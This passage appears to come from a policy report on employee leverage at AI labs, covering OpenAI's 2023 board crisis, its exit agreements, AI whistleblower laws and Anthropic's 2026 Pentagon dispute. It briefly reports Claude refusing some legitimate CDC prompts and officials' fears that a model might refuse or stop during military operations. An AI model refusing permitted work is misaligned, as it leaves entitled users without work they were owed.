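Without Microsoft's offer, a mass resignation might have stopped or scattered OpenAI's work, but with it, Altman and most of the staff would probably have continued that work inside a for-profit company with no nonprofit board above them. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue OpenAI's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She said it had "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and given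 Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

Sutskever weakened the board further by changing sides. Early on Monday, Murati told a Microsoft executive that the board was close to resigning, and gave Sutskever's signature as the reason. At the trial, Sutskever said he had reversed himself because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, according to Piedmont Exedra.

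Many of the employees who threatened to leave for Microsoft were probably bluffing. Current and former staff told Business Insider in December 2023 that they disliked the idea of working there because they thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic (relayed in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, 2023). Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and some doubted that it would (Best of AI's summary of the same report). But the directors could not tell how many people would go. If even a third had left, OpenAI would have lost more than 250 people at once.

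### The share sale

OpenAI's employees were also weeks away from a chance to sell some of their stock. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had offered to buy shares at a company valuation of $86 billion. OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange, so a sale like this was the main way for staff to turn them into cash.

The firing put the share sale in doubt. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to fail or the price to drop, according to The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. On Monday, Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive kept working on it, assuming he would return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Once he did, the sale was going ahead again, and The Information's *Thrive-Led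 OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* put its size at up to $1 billion or possibly more. Divided equally among the staff, $1 billion would have been about $1.3 million each, although other shareholders could sell too.

Nobody can say how many employees signed for the money, because they had reason to sign the same letter whether they wanted to save the mission as they understood it, liked Altman or wanted to cash out. The financial motive still matters because of how OpenAI's founders had designed the board. McCauley testified that the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors". But paying employees in stock gave them, like the investors, an interest in the company's value, and the directors could not run a lab without employees.

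### Pressure to sign

Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign the petition, according to Wccftech. This is easy to believe. The chief technology officer's name came first, hundreds of colleagues were posting hearts and the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people" online, and Altman might soon be back in charge. By Monday night only 23 people had not signed, so anyone who held out was conspicuous. Reluctant signers also had reason to keep quiet afterwards, because OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign exit agreements, revealed in 2024, that restricted criticism of the company.

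Signing the letter did not necessarily mean supporting Altman, either. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less devoted to safety. She had understood that Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating, according to a trial report reposted by Sarkariforms. Microsoft's offer therefore led some employees to sign because they wanted to avoid moving there, even though the letter threatened that they would.

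All this makes 97% a poor measure of how many employees trusted Altman, thought the board was wrong or would have left, but most of the staff probably did support the letter. If a third of the signatories had signed only under pressure, the other 498 would still have been 65% of the staff. No published account suggests that as many as a third did, and none gives a count. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also wrote that weekend, before the letter, that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign. Microsoft wanted Altman's team, but Scott was writing to colleagues, and some researchers had already quit.

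### What the staff's victory did to oversight

Employees had most of the leverage, but Microsoft helped choose the replacements for the directors they forced out. In text messages on Tuesday, Altman asked Nadella and Scott about possible directors, and they rejected some of them. GeekWire reported from the trial that one of the people Nadella opposed was Diane Greene, who had run Google Cloud during the Maven protest. Nadella said he objected because of her ties to a competitor, that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion, and that the board could have ignored it. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors had formally appointed the new ones. Nadella said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety".

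Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those who had left. During 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very powerful AI under human control, and Campbell's team, which studied the risks of AGI. It might have disbanded them under the old board too, since commercial pressure had been growing for years. But two of the directors most likely to object were gone, and their successors knew that the staff had forced out a board for firing the chief executive.

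Strong staff leverage does not necessarily make a lab more cautious. Most of OpenAI's signatories did not sign to oppose safety, and some thought they were protecting it, but they defeated the directors who had tried to hold the chief executive to account, partly over safety reviews. Employees could do the same to a board that delayed a profitable model or turned down a large defense contract shortly before a share sale. At Anthropic, the special stock planned for employees might give them a formal vote in such a dispute.

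Employees who oppose a contract would struggle to repeat what OpenAI's staff did. In 2023, staff, executives and investors all wanted Altman back, and Microsoft was prepared to hire everybody. Employees who object to a military contract would usually face executives who want to sign it and investors who want the revenue. Rival labs might hire the best of them, but they would have little reason to move to a rival that sells to the same military.

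## OpenAI's exit agreements and the protection of whistleblowers, 2024 to 2026

Owning shares gave OpenAI's employees a reason to act together in 2023, but it also gave the company leverage over anyone who left. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing stock they had already earned. News of these agreements prompted an open letter from staff at two labs and helped persuade lawmakers to write whistleblower protections specifically for AI companies.

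### What leavers had to sign

Departing employees who signed OpenAI's exit agreements promised never to criticize the company and not to reveal that they had signed. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that the promise not to criticize ruled out even criticism based on public facts. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, described the secrecy promise to a US Senate committee in September 2024. He said that anyone who did not sign "would lose all the equity", according to the San Francisco Public Press.

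Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such contracts against genuine whistleblowers. But the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that a contract can deter people even if a court might later throw it out. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at stake by refusing to sign.

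The agreements made resignations much less informative. Suppose ten people resign from a lab, five because its work alarms them and five for ordinary reasons. If four of the alarmed ones explain themselves in public, six people leave quietly, only one of them alarmed, so an outsider can reasonably find a quiet departure reassuring. If all ten sign an agreement like OpenAI's, all ten leave quietly and half of them are alarmed. The secrecy clause made this worse, because outsiders who had never heard of the agreements would still find quiet departures reassuring.

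Silence also made resignations less damaging to OpenAI, because a former employee who cannot explain what went wrong deters few recruits. Kokotajlo's refusal made his resignation more damaging, because few people would risk $2 million to express a worry they did not hold.

### The safety teams and the retreat

Saunders had resigned in February 2024, increasingly concerned about how aggressively OpenAI was pursuing AGI. In mid-May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned within hours of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman six months earlier, said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. The exit agreements became public the same week, so outsiders could no longer assume that friendly farewells were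 candid.

These departures had little visible effect on OpenAI's direction. The Superalignment team's work was important to the company's mission, but OpenAI could ship its next product without the team, so losing its members did little harm to the business.

OpenAI quickly apologized for the clauses in its exit agreements, promised not to enforce them and said it would remove them from future contracts. One probable reason is that the agreements threatened every employee's stock. Even an engineer with no opinion about AI risk would face the same choice as Kokotajlo when they left. The press coverage was also bad, and the company had little to gain by defending the clauses once they were public.

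OpenAI employees then filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in July 2024. According to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), the complaint alleged that OpenAI had required staff to give up the rewards that Congress intended for whistleblowers, and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025.

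The employees turned to a financial regulator because no law specifically covered dangerous AI. They argued that a company that breaks its public safety commitments misleads its investors. Wilson and colleagues observe that, under this reasoning, employees of a lab that had made no commitments would have nothing to report. Staff at a safety-focused lab are better placed because their employer has made many commitments that they could report it for breaking.

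### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

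1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let these people raise concerns in public too, provided they protect trade secrets.
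4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last principle is the most demanding for a company, because the employee would in practice decide when the other channels had failed. OpenAI has not accepted it. In a statement on its reporting policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

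### What the law protects

That exception covers only what the law protects. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has protected those in particular industries, such as aviation, railroads and nuclear power, but not in AI. Most people who build the leading models work in California, so they depend mainly on state law.

| Law | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom | Remedy |
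|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry, but not contractors | Anything they reasonably believe violates a law or regulation | Government agencies, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Lawsuit for damages, court orders, fines of up to $10,000 |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or violations of SB 53's safety rules | State attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | Court orders, legal fees, a heavy burden of proof on the employer |
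| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Substantial and specific dangers the company fails to address, security vulnerabilities, legal violations | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress, or inside the company | Complaint to the Labor Department, then a federal lawsuit |
| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, board members | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Inside the company, national or EU authorities, and the public in limited cases | Compensation and interim relief through national courts |

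Section 1102.5 is a strong law, but it protects only reports of legal violations, which leaves a large gap. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a lab whose tests show that users can, with some effort, get extremely effective help from a new model in making a biological weapon. The lab releases the model anyway, and an employee tells the government. If the release broke no law, section 1102.5 would not stop the lab from firing that employee. New York's general whistleblower law also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers that involve no legal violation, so an employee in a lab's Manhattan office could be better protected for making the same report than one at its San Francisco headquarters.

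SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, partly fills the gap. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have further duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. By that count, the law did not yet cover Anthropic, which had publicly supported it.

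SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This provision therefore does not protect an employee who expects 49 deaths, or one who expects thousands of deaths from a cyberattack that a person directs.

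The text of SB 53 published by FindLaw does not require harm to have occurred before an employee is protected. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities "pose" a danger, and the definition of catastrophic risk covers future harm. The San Francisco Public Press, however, reported that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred.

The newspaper's criticism of who qualifies for protection is better founded. Earlier drafts covered all employees, contractors, advisers and board members. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 narrowed this to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A court might read those words to include everyone who works on information security, or only a small team that studies catastrophes. Contractors, who do much of the labs' safety testing, have no protection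 under either California law unless a court decides they are employees.

Employees outside the protected group can still report violations of SB 53, because section 1102.5 covers violations of any law. This may matter more than the catastrophe provision. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Staff at those companies can now report a broken safety promise to the state without presenting it as securities fraud.

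These protections don't help much with the contracts that staff have protested against. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. An engineer who thought that a lawful military use of a model could kill hundreds of people could not rely on the catastrophe provision when reporting it. Mass surveillance also falls outside the definition unless it causes deaths or damage on that scale. These employees would have to show that the use was illegal, which is usually the point in dispute.

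SB 53 makes retaliation easier for employees to prove. They have to show only that a protected report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. The law also bars developers from using contracts to stop protected employees from making these reports. A developer therefore could not lawfully use an agreement like OpenAI's to keep them from going to the attorney general, though it could still try to use one to keep them from talking to a newspaper.

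The penalties for retaliation are weak. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. A successful lawsuit could cost far more, but lawyers disagree about how much SB 53 allows. The Institute for Law & AI expects that whistleblowers could claim damages, while Tech Policy Press's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages. SB 53's whistleblower protections add to remedies under other laws instead of replacing them, so the uncertainty is greatest for an employee who reported a danger that broke no law.

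The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be broader than SB 53 in most respects. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It sets no minimum number of deaths, covers contractors and prevents companies from using contracts to waive its protections. Complaints could be slow to resolve, however. Wilson and colleagues note that the Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate a Boeing whistleblower's retaliation complaint. They therefore want AI employees to be able to go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. The bill was still in a Senate committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

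The EU protects the widest range of people and is the only one of the four that explicitly allows them to go public. They can do so if they have reported to the company or an authority and received no appropriate response in time. They can also do so if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, that an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone might destroy the evidence. The report must still concern a breach of EU law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a developer that ignores a danger may well be breaking it. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It is also doubtful how much the directive would help an employee in San Francisco.

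### Reporting inside the lab

Most whistleblowers go to their employer first. Three quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had done so, compared with 95% of those in the retaliation cases the SEC documented, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. If the first figure holds for whistleblowers in general, those who went to their employer first were about six times as likely to end up in a retaliation case as those who did not. This is a rough comparison between different groups of people, and the gap exists partly because employers cannot punish a report they never hear about.

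In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee expected that reporting through official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another had not known that the government offered a way to report concerns, and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. These quotations don't show how common such views are, but legal protections are of little use to employees who don't know about them.

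In July 2025, AIWI and more than 35 other signatories began asking labs to publish their whistleblowing policies so that employees and outsiders could judge them. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI had already published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over the exit agreements. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of labs published in November, Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private.

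The following month, Anthropic published the part of its whistleblowing policy that covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on the safeguards that increasingly capable models need. Reports go to Jared Kaplan, the executive responsible for the scaling policy, or to the company's president if they concern Kaplan. Anthropic also promised to monitor and review how well the system works. Other kinds of misconduct fall under policies it had not released. An employee could use the published channel to object to a military contract only if the contract also broke the scaling policy.

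In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page Raising Concerns Policy with a 13-page one. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive from any frontier lab, and said Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published theirs. But AIWI found no sign that employees could appeal a decision or legally enforce the company's promises beyond what the law already required. It also repeated the National Whistleblower Center's warning that a company's lawyers have to act in the company's interest, not the whistleblower's.

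OpenAI's policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently, though staff can report either anonymously. A misconduct report leads to an investigation of whether someone broke a law or company rule. For a safety concern, OpenAI (2026) describes the goal as checking whether "the right decision makers" made the decision with sufficient information. An employee could therefore show that a release or contract was dangerous and learn that the proper executives had already considered the danger and gone ahead. The channel can alert leaders to a problem they missed, but it gives staff little help when leaders know about the problem and disagree.

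A published whistleblowing policy is not necessarily a good one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an overall score of 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7. Google scored slightly higher than OpenAI overall even though it scored only 2 for making its policy accessible and OpenAI scored 10. These scores predate the publication of Anthropic's policy and the revision of OpenAI's.

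SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Sharing reports with directors could help staff who think managers are keeping bad news from the board. But the law does not stop a company from trying to identify who made a report, which is easier when fewer people can use the channel. An employee who reports in good faith but without "reasonable cause" may have no claim if the company identifies and punishes them.

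### Trade secrets and security

OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. Sunny Gandhi, whose youth-led group Encode AI co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had made this argument while legislators were writing the bill. Gandhi thought that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly.

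If the law protected every disclosure about an advanced model, a company could hire a rival's researcher and obtain the rival's methods, or even its model weights, the numbers set during training. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals and hostile governments reproduce it.

Lawmakers can avoid most of the risk to trade secrets by protecting only disclosures to people who will keep the information secret. Since 2016, US trade secret law has given immunity to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Wilson and colleagues add that a whistleblower can often report that a model failed a safety test without revealing how the company built it, and that few whistleblowers have exposed trade secrets. SB 53 and the federal bill both protect reports to officials but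 not to the press, so trade secrets are a weak reason to oppose either one.

Employees lose some leverage if they can report only to regulators. OpenAI gave up its exit agreements after news coverage, and one employee in the survey thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns. A confidential report puts pressure on a lab only if the official who receives it can act. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. If the federal government is the lab's customer, an employee who objects to how the government uses a model would be reporting to a branch of that same government. Separate, stricter rules apply to classified work.

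### Cases so far

No court appears to have ruled on a retaliation claim under SB 53, and the EU protection is only a few months old. The nearest thing to a test is a lawsuit that engineer Devin Kim filed against xAI in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected his calls for safety mechanisms, then fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. xAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

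SB 53's protections began more than three months after Kim lost his job, so his case will probably depend on older California law. To fit that law, his complaint presents his warning about danger as a warning about lawbreaking, claiming that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts".

OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect. Sayidali and colleagues write that in the previous few weeks she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if she could prove that OpenAI fired her for objecting, SB 53's catastrophe provision would be unlikely to help her. A chatbot can seriously harm children without causing anywhere near 50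 deaths in a single incident, so she would probably need to show that she had reported a violation of some law.

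## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, 2026

Anthropic's leaders refused the terms that the Pentagon demanded in early 2026, so employees did not have to stop the company from accepting them. Anthropic lost most of its military business as a result. The refusal also led to two lawsuits, one of which has so far gone in Anthropic's favor and the other against it.

### The contract and the red lines

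US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and that November Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon to supply it to them. Some employees asked whether the military might use Claude in operations that killed people. At a staff meeting late that year, Amodei reassured them by comparing the work to helping the government with paperwork, according to *A 'Vibe Battle' Shattered Pentagon's Tie with Anthropic* (2026), a blog's repost of what appears to be a *Wall Street Journal* story. In January 2026 the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

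The most detailed record of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It describes a special usage policy for the Pentagon that allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two prohibitions, Anthropic's red lines, were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do. Both were in force in July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

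That fall, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

From December to March, Amodei argued by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also wrote that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

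A promise to obey the law did not satisfy Amodei because US law permits some domestic surveillance, as he pointed out in emails quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). A model could also search far more lawfully collected data than human analysts could read. Michael replied that the limits were "just not workable".

### The ultimatum

Amodei and Hegseth met at the Pentagon on February 24. According to the court's account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Together, these threats treated Anthropic as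 both essential and a danger to national security. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the position "incoherent" (Kahn, *In its fight with the Pentagon*, 2026).

Palantir's chief technology officer had already suggested a workaround that would let Anthropic accept the Pentagon's wording while keeping some safeguards. Anthropic turned it down, though OpenAI later accepted something similar. On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms.

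The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Michael still called with a last offer. According to *A 'Vibe Battle' Shattered Pentagon's Tie with Anthropic*, some people at Anthropic had thought a deal was nearly done, but the company rejected the offer because it seemed to allow analysis of large amounts of data on US residents. Michael disputes that description. Moments later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

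Neither side had given up on a deal. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic had also recently learned that it had been in line for a Pentagon contract to use AI to control drones and had lost its chance because of the dispute. Its leaders were evidently willing to do substantial military work.

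### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon denied wanting to cross either red line. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, and called "all lawful purposes" a "simple, common-sense request", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026).

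Officials insisted that no company should dictate military decisions, and they also objected on practical grounds. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said that it was often unclear what counted as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate with Anthropic over every case or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one.

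Missile defense was the hardest case, because a system with only seconds to react may have to fire without waiting for a person. In early December, Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if missiles were heading for the United States, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. A defense official described Amodei's reply as an offer to take a call and work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense. Michael later declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call for permission in real time to make an exception to a red line.

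Michael was also alarmed by how much the military relied on Claude, which until shortly before the deadline was the only model approved for classified work. He told Fortune (2026) that he had imagined a guardrail or a refusal cutting off the software during the next fight, when the Pentagon was "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

Some outsiders thought the Pentagon had a point. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions, though he thought Congress should set the rules for military AI. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, argued in a published statement that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

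Michael's worry about refusals had some basis, because Claude had already refused legitimate government work. In 2025 it turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, apparently because of safeguards against helping make biological weapons. But the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic could not monitor or shut down the version it supplied to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. Some risk remained, because a model's training can still lead it to refuse.

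The Pentagon had alternatives to a blacklist. It could have bought from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. It could also have asked for a rule against sudden changes. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves.

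### The lawsuits

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts. It challenged one designation in California, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company. It challenged the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

In California, Judge Lin suspended all three measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo by Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the penalties. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it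 had no way to do either. Lin also found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage when they had kept negotiating and were discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war.

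On September 25, the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the majority considered the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product or extract data from it, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

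Henderson's reading fits the facts better, because Anthropic told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow, which a saboteur would not have done. But judges are reluctant to overrule the military on national security, especially during a war, and Katsas's concern about unexpected refusals does not depend on Anthropic having bad intentions.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision by mid-November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain the lost work. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of the department's classified AI workload had already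 moved off Anthropic's models.

### What Anthropic's staff did

Much of what reporters wrote about opinion inside Anthropic came from unnamed sources. In mid-February, one person told Axios that the company had to navigate "internal disquiet among its engineers" over working with the Pentagon. This is the most direct report of staff pressure during the negotiations, but it comes from a single source and doesn't indicate how many engineers were unhappy. Their discomfort seems to have been with military work in general. It had not stopped Anthropic from seeking the drone contract or giving up most of its restrictions.

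Less than two weeks later, The Philadelphia Inquirer, carrying a *Washington Post* story, reported that Amodei's position had "won support from his employees". It did not give a number or quote any employees. The two reports are compatible, because engineers uneasy about military work would have had reason to welcome limits on it.

According to Kahn, the idea that staff would resign if Anthropic gave in came from "some outside commentators", who were reasoning from Anthropic's culture and its founders' departure from OpenAI. That is a sensible guess about people who joined for the mission, but it is not evidence that anyone threatened to leave. Mrinank Sharma did leave Anthropic that month, but his farewell letter gave no specific reason.

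Employees of OpenAI and Google also backed Anthropic in an open letter and a court brief. Their support shows that staff at other labs cared about the red lines, but it is little evidence of what Anthropic's own staff would have done if the company had accepted the terms.

The emails and a leaked memo show what Amodei told the Pentagon and his staff. In the court's account of the emails, he based his argument on Claude's reliability and gaps in surveillance law, not on what his employees would accept. Even if he was worried about his employees, he might not have said so, because telling the Pentagon that his engineers could veto a contract would have confirmed its fears about relying on Anthropic.

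Amodei wrote the memo on February 27, hours after the designation. In it, he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon contract as "safety theater" and told employees that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had held to its red lines "with integrity". According to The Decoder, he also accused Sam Altman of weakening public support for Anthropic and so making it easier for the administration to punish the company. Amodei clearly wanted his staff to understand the refusal and be proud of it. But he wrote the memo after the decision, so it is weak evidence that employees influenced the refusal.

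The Pentagon also used the leaked memo against Anthropic. Michael cited it in court as a reason to distrust the company, though Judge Lin noted that it became public only after Hegseth had signed the designation.

An earlier question from inside Anthropic may have done more damage. After the Maduro raid, someone at the company asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used Claude. A senior official told Axios that the question came from an executive and implied disapproval, because people had been shot during the raid. *A 'Vibe Battle' Shattered Pentagon's Tie with Anthropic* describes the person only as an employee. Anthropic said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation. Michael's memo still listed Anthropic's questions about the use of its technology among the reasons the company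 was a risk. If a customer treats a question as a sign of disloyalty, employees can make a dispute worse just by asking how their product is used.

### How many people would have had to leave

The leverage condition gives a rough estimate of how many departures managers would have had to fear. The value of the deal, *V*, was at most $200 million in revenue, not profit, over two years. The cost of refusing, *P*, depended on what the government would do. Anthropic later told the court that the full penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which implies at least $2 billion.

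The cost of losing each person is harder to estimate. The table uses the $4 million from the invented example at the start and the $32 million per employee that Microsoft was prepared to spend on OpenAI's team in 2023. It leaves out the cost of delays and lost recruits.

| What managers expected to lose by refusing | Total | Departures to match it, at $4 million each | Departures to match it, at $32 million each |
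|---|---|---|---|
| The contract only | $200 million | 50 | 7 |
| The contract, plus a 10% chance of losing $2 billion | $400 million | 100 | 13 |
| The contract, plus a certain loss of $2 billion | $2.2 billion | 550 | 69 |

When the talks began in the fall of 2025, nobody had mentioned a designation, and fear of losing seven star researchers could have justified refusing the terms. After the February 24 meeting, managers who took Hegseth's threat at face value could have justified refusing only if they expected about 70 such researchers, or 550 less costly employees, to leave. No report about Anthropic's staff describes anything on that scale. Managers may have thought that Hegseth was bluffing or that a court would stop him, but they were taking a large risk.

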